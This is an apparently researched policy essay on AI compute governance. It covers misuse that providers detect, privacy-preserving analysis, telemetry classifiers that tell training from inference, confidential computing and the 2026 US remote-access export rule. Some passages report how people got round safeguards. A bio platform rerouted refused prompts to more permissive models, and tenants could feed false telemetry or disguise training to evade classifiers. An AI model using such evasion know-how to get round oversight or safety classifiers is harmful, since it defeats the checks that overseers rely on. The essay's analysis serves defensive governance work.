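A reseller can hide who is using a model even if the provider reads every prompt. One network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When the provider banned one account, another took its place.

Some of these hidden users didn't know they were using Claude. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had forwarded some of their own users' requests to Claude. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 in ten days and showed Claude's answers to users who thought they came from Moonshot's model. One of those users was analysing surveillance footage of a single person, and Anthropic judged that the user was probably connected to the Chinese military. The account details Anthropic had for this user were fraudulent, but the prompts were very revealing.

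In another case, Anthropic's classifier blocked a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The investigation led to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude. The platform used a zero-retention service to hide the scientists' queries. Its developers also used Claude through accounts outside that service, and they mentioned the scientists as customers in their conversations. Those conversations seem to have been an important source for the investigators.

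Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days, and the scientists kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention. The platform's developers then changed their software to send biology questions to more permissive models. They tested the change with prompts Claude would normally refuse, and the test failed if any of them reached Claude. Blocking dangerous requests is still worthwhile, but the evidence may then end up with a provider that isn't looking for it.

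Criminals may divide work among providers simply because different models are good at different things. A Chinese studio used Claude to run over 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, while other companies' models suggested replies for its human workers and made the pictures. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. But its instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed that users were paying to talk to machines they thought were people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) also found that such activity rarely stays on one platform.

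Anyone who owns suitable hardware can avoid providers entirely by running an open-weight model on it. The queries then stay on the user's machine, and the model's developer has no account to ban. If the user rents the machine instead, the cloud operator has billing records, and if a commercial host runs the model, the host has the queries. OpenAI learned from one Chinese user's reports that a strategy of covert online operations favoured locally installed open-weight models. It learned this only because the user also used ChatGPT, which others presumably avoid.

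Even with a complete log, a provider can't tell what a user does with an answer. In one biology case, someone spent about an hour using Claude to write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The research could help people weaken such a virus or make it more dangerous. Anthropic didn't claim that the scientists in the biology cases intended harm, and it could seldom tell from the queries whether anyone had carried out the experiments.

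### Privacy and aggregate analysis

People tell AI models about their illnesses, their legal problems and their employers' secrets. A government that wanted to find dissidents or learn a competitor's plans would value logs of these queries much more than a record of power use. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy more directly than monitoring training runs does, and that the law on it is underdeveloped.

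Anthropic's reports illustrate the worry. In September, Anthropic predicted that as more people use AI models, the companies serving them will keep learning things about threats that governments don't know. Moonshot forwarded people's requests to Anthropic without their knowledge, and Anthropic's staff learned enough about some of them to describe their work in public. Anthropic did not create that situation, and the findings were important, but those users had no chance to object.

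One reply is that much of the public value comes from patterns, which analysts can study without reading individual conversations. Anthropic described a system for this, Clio, in 2024. It works in four steps:

1. A model extracts general features from each conversation, such as its topic and language.
2. Software groups conversations with similar features.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each group, leaving out private details, and the system discards groups that are too small.
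4. A model arranges the groups into a hierarchy for analysts to browse.

Anthropic's Clio system can show an analyst, for example, that many people use Claude to debug websites, without showing anyone's code. Clio also helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although no single conversation stood out.

Clio is useful to forecasters and researchers who want to know how people use AI in general, but much less useful for catching a lone user planning something terrible. The minimum group size that keeps an innocent person's conversation private also hides that user's. To stop the spam, Anthropic also had to trace it to particular accounts. Clio limits what most analysts see, but Anthropic still holds the original conversations for as long as its retention terms allow.

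Investigators can narrow a search by institution instead. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so even this targeted search mainly exposed the work of people doing nothing wrong. Anthropic now wants to verify users and their institutions and retain some data so that it can safely offer help with advanced biology. Scientists could reasonably accept those conditions for a few dangerous subjects, as long as Anthropic doesn't extend them to everyone else.

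## Can training be recognised without reading a customer's code or data?

A cloud operator can meter a customer's chips for months, but the European and American reporting thresholds apply only to training. If the operator can recognise training from its measurements, it can tell a regulator what kind of work the chips did without opening the customer's files. Otherwise, it knows only how much compute the customer used and has to ask what it was for. The same applies to a chip seller that receives measurements from its customers' machines.

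Heim and colleagues think operators could probably learn to classify workloads from data that most of them already collect. However, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists both classifying and verifying workloads as unsolved problems. The disagreement could matter a lot for a treaty like the one drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would ban large training runs while permitting some inference. Owners would have to switch off any chips that the treaty's inspectors couldn't clear of prohibited work. If inspectors couldn't tell training from inference, owners would have to switch off chips that were only running permitted inference.

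### What training does to a chip

To answer a question, a chip runs data through the model in one direction, called a forward pass. In training, the chip also runs a backward pass to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, then an optimiser update to change the weights. The forward pass takes about two operations per weight per token and the backward pass about four, so the usual rule of thumb for training is six operations per weight per token.

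Training on a given number of tokens takes about three times as much energy as inference on them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) calls this a fundamental constraint on anyone trying to hide training, but an observer outside the model doesn't know how many tokens the chip processed. A chip answering queries at full speed can also look very busy. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, and 101 of them had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range typical of training.

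The pattern over time is more informative. A training run repeats the same few steps many thousands of times, so its power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The optimiser update is particularly distinctive. According to *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026), memory speed probably limits this step, so the chip does less arithmetic and its power draw briefly dips. When many chips train one model, they must also exchange results at regular points before they can continue. Inference has no backward pass or optimiser update, and users' queries arrive less regularly.

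### The 95% figure

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The figure comes from *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022), which tested whether software could tell which neural network a job was running, not whether the job was AI training. The test used readings such as power, temperature and memory use from 3,430 jobs on an MIT supercomputer. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) describes the labelled jobs as covering ten models in 26 variants.

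All of the jobs were deep learning, so the 95% doesn't show that anyone could distinguish training from weather simulations or from inference. Weiss and colleagues also appear to have split the data by individual chip recording (19,481 in total) rather than by job. If so, recordings of the same job could have been used both to build the classifier and to test it, which would make the test easier. The study is still good evidence that different workloads leave different traces, but the 95% is not a detection rate for training.

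### Nine signals, once a second

Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against customers who try to evade them. Rahman and Tajdari published a test of this kind in June. They used nine signals that NVIDIA's standard management software can read without slowing the chip:

- how busy the chip and its memory are (two signals)
- the amount of memory in use
- power draw
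- temperature
- the clock speeds of the chip and its memory (two signals)
- data sent to and received from the rest of the machine (two signals)

They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200. The runs included 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their software split the recordings into 30-second windows and summarised each window in 166 numbers, including averages, variability and how regularly the readings repeated. A random forest, which combines the votes of several hundred decision trees, then classified each window.

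The classifier correctly classified 98.2% of windows from runs it had not seen. It detected 98.9% of the windows that contained training (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the windows that did not (its false-positive rate). When training was disguised in ways new to the classifier, it detected about 92% on average across twenty families of disguise, but only 43% in the hardest family.

Rahman and Tajdari also report accuracy of 99% to 100% on undisguised work, even on GPU models they did not use to build the classifier. This is hard to reconcile with a false-positive rate of 3.06%, because only training runs were disguised, so every false positive came from undisguised work. It seems safer to rely on the less favourable figures.

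### How many alarms would be right

An operator that gets an alarm wants to know how likely it is that the customer really is training a model. This depends on how common training is among the jobs it monitors, as well as on the classifier. If p is the share of jobs that are training, then:

share of alarms that are right = 0.989p ÷ (0.989p + 0.0306(1 − p))

For 10,000 jobs, this gives:

| Share of jobs that are training | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
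|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 10% | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 50% | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |

In Rahman and Tajdari's test, 97% of alarms were correct, but most of the runs were training. An operator with thousands of small customers shouldn't expect the same accuracy. If only 100 of its 10,000 jobs were training, detecting 98.9% of them would produce about 99 correct alarms, while wrongly flagging 3.06% of the other jobs would produce about 300 false ones. Three in four alarms would then be false.

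Screening jobs by size first removes most of the false alarms. Suppose billing records show that 9,800 of the 10,000 jobs used too few chip-hours to reach the threshold, and that the remaining 200 include all 100 training runs. If the operator applies the classifier only to those 200, it gets 99 correct alarms and about three false ones, compared with about 300 false ones without screening. The benefit will be smaller if many large customers run inference for millions of users, as seems increasingly likely.

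The calculation treats the published rates as rates per job, but they are rates per 30-second window. A chip that runs inference all day produces 2,880 windows, of which about 88 would be flagged at a false-positive rate of 3.06%. A sensible operator would ignore isolated alarms and wait for a long run of them. This works well if the errors are scattered at random, but badly if they come from a few inference jobs that resemble training all day. The false-positive rate for whole jobs could therefore be much lower or somewhat higher than 3.06%.

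### From one machine to a cluster

Rahman and Tajdari tested single machines with at most eight GPUs, and the largest model they trained had 70 billion weights. The 20,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would contain 2,500 eight-GPU machines, joined by a different kind of network.

The researchers expect large training runs to be easier to recognise because the chips have to communicate more. In support, they report that the classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several GPUs at once, and they cite measurements from Microsoft's Azure cloud in which inference used less power than training. This makes it plausible that training can still be recognised at scale, but nobody has published a test of a classifier on a frontier-sized cluster. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers a whole data centre with one dominant job and many smaller ones,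 but all of its power readings were generated by a mathematical model.

Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that they left out inference services with many simultaneous users, which probably account for much of what a large cloud customer does. They tested only NVIDIA chips released since 2020, and readings from the chips Google designs may look different.

### Who controls the readings

The nine signals are useful only if they are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud tenant controls its own programs but not the operating system or hypervisor beneath them. This is reasonable for a virtual machine. On bare metal, which OpenAI rents from CoreWeave, the tenant controls the software that reads the chip's counters and could send the operator false numbers. A developer that owns its data center and reports to a regulator could do the same.

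Rahman and Tajdari say that their results would then depend on three protections. The monitoring software must read the counters by a route that the customer can't tamper with. The hardware must sign the readings in a way that prevents anyone from replaying old readings from innocent work. The machine must also be able to show that nobody has replaced the classifier with one that labels everything as inference. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence collects signed descriptions of a chip's firmware, which are a step towards this but don't prove that later power readings are real.

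Another option is to measure from outside the chip. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. This is the closest thing so far to an independent replication of Rahman and Tajdari's result, using different equipment and requiring much less trust in the customer. But it covers one chip, and the inference runs included only the first of two stages, processing the prompt but not generating an answer.

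Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four disguises. The classifier built only from undisguised recordings caught 30% to 74% of training under the hardest one. They then retrained it on three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99% of training in three of the four cases and 48% to 88% in the hardest. Adding a rule designed for the hardest case raised that to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a ninety-day run would take 125 to 293 days. A company racing its competitors would find that delay very damaging, though a government with a secret programme might accept it.

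Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe to check whether a GPU was still running the customer's declared work, which is easier than recognising training. His system records the current during declared work and raises an alarm when the current later departs from that pattern. It needed no examples of training. In a day of tests on one H200, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Kimpson also built a version of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier from new recordings and got a similar result.

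One false alarm every 8.8 hours is very good for a single chip, but at that rate 20,000 separately monitored chips would raise about 55,000 false alarms a day. An inspector would therefore have to combine readings from many chips before acting. Kimpson's model had only 168 million weights, and a real inference service varies much more from hour to hour than his did. The method also depends on a complete and accurate recording of the declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor signalled an alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which an inspector would notice. But with some corrupted recordings, it missed the hidden training and raised no alarm.

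A cloud operator can fit probes to its own machines. A regulator that distrusts the operator would have to send people to install and guard the probes. This may not add to the burden of a treaty, since seven of the eight sets of proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) include on-site inspectors anyway.

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) studied what an overseer could learn without a probe and without trusting the chip or the machine around it. The overseer sends the chip puzzles and times the answers, which come back late if the chip is busy with something else. In another version, the overseer fills part of the chip's fast memory with random data and later asks for a calculation that uses it. If the customer has moved the data to make room for a model, the answer takes over 350 milliseconds longer.

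These tests can show that a chip is busy or that its memory is full, but not that it is training. Monfared and colleagues tried them alongside inference and did not calculate error rates. Continuous puzzles also slow the customer's work, and the memory test used 60 gigabytes, which would leave only a quarter of an 80-gigabyte H100's memory free. Their work is most useful as an indication of how little an overseer can establish when it cannot trust anything on the customer's side.

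### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is harder to recognise with any of these methods because it consists largely of inference. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. The model generates the text of its attempts through ordinary forward passes, and only the weight adjustment involves a backward pass.

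Developers can give these jobs to different chips. Suppose that 15,000 of a customer's 20,000 chips generate attempts and the other 5,000 update the weights. A classifier that examines each chip separately could label all 20,000 correctly, and the operator could still mistake the project for a large inference service and a separate, medium-sized training run. If the operator counted only the training chips, it would record 1.5 × 10^25 operations for a project that used 6 × 10^25.

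None of the published tests covered reinforcement learning. It is missing from the workloads listed by Gargiulo and Kulp, by Kimpson, and by Rahman and Tajdari, who do include conventional training, fine-tuning and training spread over several GPUs. The omission is serious because reinforcement learning is now a large part of frontier development, and an overseer would presumably want to recognise runs like the one METR is examining at OpenAI.

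An operator that monitors its internal network may be able to get round the problem. The chips that generate attempts need fresh copies of the weights, and the chips that update the weights need the attempts and their scores. The operator could look for this two-way traffic and treat both groups of chips as one job. Somebody would still have to decide whether the attempts count towards a training threshold, because better measurements won't settle that question.

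### Confidential computing

Measuring a chip without reading its contents doesn't guarantee confidentiality. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that other researchers have used physical signals to recover the design of neural networks and even their weights. A developer could reasonably refuse a probe on its chips that takes 10 million readings a second. But a probe that fast may be unnecessary. When Gargiulo and Kulp discarded all but one reading in 256, accuracy fell only from about 97% to 95%. A regulator could therefore require slower meters and probably lose little accuracy.

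Confidential computing offers stronger protection, because the hardware keeps a customer's code and data encrypted whenever they are outside a protected area. At first sight this makes oversight harder, since an operator that might have inspected a suspicious job no longer can. But the same hardware could let a customer prove a chosen fact about its work:

1. The customer and the overseer agree on a small checking program, for example one that adds up the operations in a training run.
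2. The customer runs that program alongside its own code in the protected area.
3. The hardware signs a statement that identifies the programs and gives the result.
4. The overseer checks the signature and learns the total, but sees none of the code or data.

As Heim and colleagues hoped, this could eventually reveal what a power meter can't, such as whether a developer ran a particular safety test or left a certain dataset out of training.

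Customers can already hide their content, because NVIDIA has sold chips with a confidential mode since the H100. Methods for proving what happened in a training run are much less developed. Ansari ranks cryptographic proof of training, a closely related idea, among the least mature of twenty mechanisms. Ansari also cites an estimate that on-chip metering, which would count operations in the hardware itself, could take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

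The protection also has weaknesses. Monfared and colleagues list repeated successful attacks on the equivalent features of Intel and AMD processors, and a cheap, practical attack that affects NVIDIA's version. NVIDIA says its confidential mode isn't meant to resist advanced physical attacks. A customer renting chips from a distant cloud can't easily attach equipment to them, so the operator could put some trust in the customer's signed statements. A developer with its own data center has both the access and a motive to tamper with the chips, so its statements would need to be backed by inspectors or tamper-resistant enclosures.

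*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method, so far only a schematic design, that does not rely on the chips. A device at the edge of the data center would record short, timestamped digital fingerprints of all traffic going in and out. If an overseer later asked, the developer would have to show that its declared work matched those fingerprints.

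### The test that would settle it

For now, the experiments support a fairly strong claim about honest customers on small machines, but they don't show that an operator could recognise a frontier training run by a customer who wanted to hide it. An operator with a large cluster could test this, since it knows what its own teams are running and could withhold that information from the people classifying the workloads.

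The test should use jobs on thousands of chips, including reinforcement learning and live inference for real users. One team would try to hide training, knowing fully how the classifier works and controlling the software on the machines as a bare-metal tenant would. The other team would get only the measurements an operator can take without the tenant's help. Both teams should agree beforehand on what counts as an alarm, then publish the results for whole jobs and how much each disguise slowed the training.

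How large the test must be depends on how the operator will use the classifier. If one job in a hundred is training and nine alarms in ten should be right, the false-positive rate can't exceed about 0.11%. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, the testers would need to run the classifier on about 2,700 jobs that aren't training without a false alarm. If the operator screens by size first, so that half of the remaining jobs are training, a rate of 11% is enough, and testers could establish it with a few dozen large inference jobs. A company such as Google or Microsoft could afford that experiment. The hiding team's results would matter more. If the team could conceal a large training run while slowing it by only a tenth, operators would have to go back to asking customers what their chips are for. If concealment slowed the run by half or more, few commercial developers would attempt it.

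## What US rules make chip suppliers and cloud operators find out about their customers

An operator that can't tell what a customer's chips are doing can still ask who the customer is. But chip suppliers and cloud operators have little commercial reason to find out who owns a customer's parent company or who the customer's own customers are. Since 2023, the US government has tried several times to make them find out.

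Supporters of such rules want to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they aren't allowed to buy. Critics doubt the government has the legal power to make companies investigate their customers in this way. They also object to the cost and to how many people would hold confidential customer lists.

### Earlier attempts

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, relied mainly on developers for information. It required them to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations to the Commerce Department, and required companies to report any cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. It also required Commerce to write rules for cloud operators.

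Commerce proposed those rules in January 2024. They would have required US cloud operators to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a customer. Operators would also have had to report any foreign customer they knew was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. They could have verified identities through paperwork alone, but they would seldom have known about a reportable training run unless they looked at the customer's code or data or the customer told them.

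Commerce had not finished the rules when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the training reports. The identity checks were based on an older order, which Trump signed in January 2021, so Commerce could still revive them. For now, they are not standard practice, as Amazon's sign-up terms show.

In its last days, the Biden administration also published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. In May 2025, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS instead issued guidance on warning signs, such as a data center that can't show it has the power and cooling for the chips it has ordered. The guidance directed exporters' attention to data centers above 10 megawatts, according to *BIS Buys A New Toaster* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Sheppard.

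In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added customer checks to the binding rules for chips sold to China itself. One condition published in the Federal Register requires the Chinese recipient to screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

### Renting instead of buying

The larger gap was outside China, where Chinese companies could apparently rent the best chips in data centers even though they couldn't lawfully buy them. As the United States tightened its controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the biggest importers of advanced American AI chips. Sheppard suspects that some chips were also smuggled into China, but questions why anyone would smuggle them when renting seemed to be legal.

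BIS responded with an interim final rule, which takes effect first and invites comments afterwards. It has been in force since 19 November 2026, and comments are open until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The main provision is a new section, 744.24, of the export regulations. A supplier needs a licence if all of these are true:

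1. It is sending advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to a foreign country, or transferring them within one.
2. It knows that they are going to a data center that provides, or will provide, access to more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power.
3. That access is for companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo. These include China, Russia and Iran.

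BIS considers each application individually, and the usual exceptions to licensing don't apply.

The rule does not cover data centers inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. Section 744.24 therefore does not stop a Chinese company from renting 10,000 chips in Virginia. The abandoned 2024 proposal would have covered that customer, because it applied to US cloud operators.

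### What 12,000,000 TPP can do

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. For an H100 using 16-bit numbers:

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832

A chip runs twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, but the numbers are half as long, so its TPP is the same. TPP therefore avoids the ambiguity about number formats that affects compute estimates based on billing records.

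The number of H100s needed to pass the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

By Sheppard's count, 334 of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips would be enough, as would four or five racks of 72 Blackwell chips, like the system found in Shanghai.

At 34% utilisation, 758 H100s perform about 2.55 × 10^17 operations per second. To reach the 10^26 operations in Biden's order, they would need:

10^26 ÷ (2.55 × 10^17) ≈ 3.9 × 10^8 seconds, or about 12.4 years

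They would take about 15 months to reach the European threshold of 10^25. The new threshold is therefore far too low to single out frontier training. It is also less than half of the 26,900,000 TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy each year without a licence.

One argument for a low threshold is that the same 758 chips could complete a run of 10^23 operations, more than AlphaFold 2 needed, in under five days. But many more customers would meet it, so the checks couldn't be limited to a handful of developers.

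It isn't clear whether computing power rented by different companies is added together when applying the threshold. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s in the same data center, and they exceed the threshold only when combined. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to the access that covered companies receive, which suggests combining their computing power. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to access by a single company. BIS should settle this in the final version, because a data center with many small Chinese tenants might need a licence only if their computing power is combined.

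The rule also counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single unit, and says a digital link is enough. An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips among several buildings on one network.

A customer might still get enough chips by renting from several operators. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s from each of 51 operators, giving it about 38,000, enough to reach 10^26 operations in ninety days at the same utilisation. If the company connected the sites itself, they might well count as linked, but each operator would know only about its own 750 chips, so no supplier would know that a licence was needed. Training one model across so many small sites would be slow and awkward, which gives some protection, but the chips could easily answer queries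 separately.

### What suppliers must now find out

A supplier can't avoid the rule by failing to ask questions. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" under the export regulations includes being aware that something is highly probable. To show that it lacked knowledge, a supplier is expected to obtain information about the foreign data center's customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks must establish whether persons in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of the data center's customers.

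Suppose a data center in Japan orders 2,000 H100s. Previously the server maker might have recorded the buyer's name, the delivery address and a promise not to resell. Now it also needs to know about the data center's tenants. If a Singaporean company whose ultimate parent is in Shenzhen will rent 1,000 of the chips, the server maker needs a licence.

A supplier that follows the rule will know, at least roughly, who will use its chips as well as who bought them, which only the cloud operator used to know. The company that deals directly with the data center is best placed to ask, and that is often a server maker or distributor rather than NVIDIA. But Jensen Huang's claim of very little visibility beyond direct customers is now a weaker excuse. NVIDIA requires foreign neoclouds to use a tracking tool, but it reports where the chips are, not who owns the company renting them.

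Katten and WilmerHale say that a supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use if the data center refuses to answer its questions or doesn't know the answers. According to an account in the National Law Review (2026), refusal is a red flag that the supplier must resolve before going ahead. These are probably two stages of the same process. The supplier can look for the information elsewhere, but if it ships without resolving the doubt, it can't later claim ignorance.

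Most of the information stays with the supplier unless BIS asks for it, much as Heim and colleagues proposed for cloud operators.

One part of the rule does require routine reports. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever their use, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. For those exempt shipments, the supplier must report to BIS every month. National Law Review lists the contents:

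- the parties and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product, its export classification and its TPP
- the quantity and the date

The list omits serial numbers, which Gigabyte needed to trace its servers. BIS could add them with little extra work, since suppliers already record them.

### When the tenants change

A data center operator has to keep checking its customers for as long as it has the chips. It might have only Japanese tenants when the chips arrive, then sign up a large Chinese one a year later. BIS treats such a change of use as a new "transfer", so whoever has the chips must get authorisation first, even if they had no part in importing them. A supplier that ships without a licence must warn the recipient about this requirement.

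The rule gives a transition period to data centers that were already serving covered companies when BIS published it. Those providing a "significant" amount of computing power must obtain a licence within 90 days of 19 November, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". A slow decision by BIS could therefore interrupt a service even if the operator applied promptly.

The rule doesn't define "significant". According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), it is reasonable to expect the term to include anything above 12,000,000 TPP. An operator just below that figure might still want written confirmation from BIS.

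BIS also claims that some of these services were already illegal. In 2023 it banned exports of advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, wherever the chips went. It now says the ban covers chips in a third country if a Chinese company is the main remote user, with more than half of the data center's computing power. Companies that broke the 2023 rule under this interpretation "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure", according to BIS.

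Sheppard ridicules the idea that the ban existed all along without anyone noticing, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) describes earlier guidance, dated 31 May 2026, in which BIS said that the 2023 restriction applies to a Chinese company's subsidiaries abroad. That guidance warned companies selling chips to such subsidiaries but gave little warning to those renting chips to them.

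The retroactive claim may also reduce what BIS learns. An operator that applies for a licence has to describe its Chinese customers, and in doing so may admit to three years of violations. Some operators will probably drop those customers and say nothing. If BIS mainly wants to know who rented what, it should promise lenient treatment to operators that come forward.

### Does buying answers count?

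A Chinese company may not need to rent chips if it can buy a model's answers over the internet. It is uncertain whether the rule covers such purchases.

It does cover some indirect access. According to A&O Shearman, a data center's supplier may need a licence even if the data center's customer's only connection to a restricted country is that it "trains or supplies models" for an end user there. For example, the chips count if a Singaporean developer rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a company in Shanghai.

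Now suppose the Singaporean developer keeps the model and sells the Shanghai company access to it through an API. "Supplying" a model could mean only handing over its weights, or it could also include running it for a customer. The second reading would fit BIS's purpose, because the customer benefits from the chips either way. But it would be hard to apply. If 10,000 chips serve a million users and 5% of the queries come from China, BIS would have to decide whether Chinese companies have access to all 10,000 chips, which is far above the threshold, or to the equivalent of 500, which is below it.

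The law firms' summaries don't resolve this, so a cautious API provider using foreign data centers should ask BIS. The answer would matter most to companies that host open-weight models for customers around the world. It would also determine whether cloud operators have to ask API providers about the ownership of their users.

### The case for the rule

BIS (2026) argues that companies shouldn't be able to get around restrictions on American chips by using them remotely in third countries. This is a strong point, because if the aim is to limit the computing power available to Chinese developers, it makes little difference whether the chips are in Shanghai or in Johor. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule, saying it closed gaps that China had used "for years" (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

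The rule also uses the US government's leverage over the supply of chips. A foreign data center operator may not care about an American regulator's questions, but it wants its next shipment of chips, and the supplier can legally justify withholding that shipment until the operator answers. The operator already knows its tenants' names, so the additional work is mainly tracing who owns them, which it can do without knowing what the chips are computing.

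### Legal authority and the Remote Access Security Act

In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, reasoning that a cloud operator doesn't send its customer any goods, software or technology. It reaffirmed this advice in 2014. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the new rule narrows that exemption considerably but leaves part of it in place.

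BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it explicit power over remote access. The bill had some bipartisan support but had not become law when WilmerHale wrote on 18 November. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. WilmerHale points out that BIS has now acted without the new statute it seems to have thought it needed.

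BIS can argue that section 744.24 regulates hardware. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) summarises the existing statute as letting it control exports and transfers of "items" and restrict them for particular end uses. This argument is strong for a new shipment to a data center that plans to serve Chinese customers. It is much weaker when the chips stay in the same rack, with the same owner, and the operator signs a contract with a new tenant. BIS has to call the change of tenant a transfer, and a court might well disagree. The supplier's duty to ask questions before shipping would probably survive such a ruling, but the operator's duty to seek permission later might not.

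### Burden and confidentiality

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and operators may need to learn who their customers' customers are, who owns them and how they use the chips, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to this information. Contracts often allow disclosure where the law requires it, but a tenant could argue that the law doesn't require it here. A Japanese operator that withholds its tenants' details, for example, may be breaking no law that applies to it, even though it won't get its chips.

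Operators also face a wider burden than the threshold suggests, because they should check the ownership of every customer, including those renting a few chips. Heim and colleagues wanted operators to leave small customers alone. BIS could come closer to that by accepting a simple declaration from customers renting fewer than, say, 50 H100s, and requiring documents only from larger ones. Operators would still need to watch for customers that split their orders to stay below that limit.

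Privacy is less of a problem than it is with queries, since the information mostly concerns companies and doesn't include what they compute. But a customer list is valuable, and the supplier receiving it may also sell to the operator's competitors. The supplier needs to know about the data center's checks and their results, but it doesn't necessarily need every tenant's name. An outside auditor could examine the list and certify that no covered company will exceed the threshold. BIS would have to say whether that counts as "sufficient information".

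### Ownership and use

Whether the rule applies depends mainly on who owns the customer. A Chinese animation studio that rents 800 H100s to train a video model is covered, while a Singaporean-owned company can rent 8,000 for any purpose as long as it isn't working for a covered company. This test is crude if the concern is dangerous use. A customer willing to lie can also evade it easily, because a front company with a local owner on paper can pass an ordinary check.

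The main reply is that operators can establish who owns a customer more reliably than how the customer uses the chips. Corporate registers and bank records provide evidence of ownership, though they are sometimes false, whereas nobody has shown that an operator can recognise a hidden training run on a large cluster. BIS can also consider use afterwards, when it reviews a licence application. The animation studio's supplier can apply and explain what the chips are for, although BIS would then depend on the studio's description.

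The rule's one important exception already depends on what the computing power is used for. No licence is needed if the data center provides it only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products or content, and the supplier files information about the arrangement with BIS. A Chinese online shop could rent several thousand chips to choose which products to show its customers. The definition excludes systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software.

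An operator would struggle to check this. Ranking products and writing text can both be inference, and none of the published classifiers described earlier was designed to separate them. The shop could also retrain its recommender every night, which would look like training and still be allowed. BIS will mostly have to rely on what the customer says, unless it makes the exception conditional on inspections or on letting the operator see which programs run on the chips.

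## Can one party's records check what another party says?

A regulator that can't verify a company's claim directly can still check whether another party's records contradict it. For example, a developer's report of its training compute should roughly match the cloud operator's bill for the chips.

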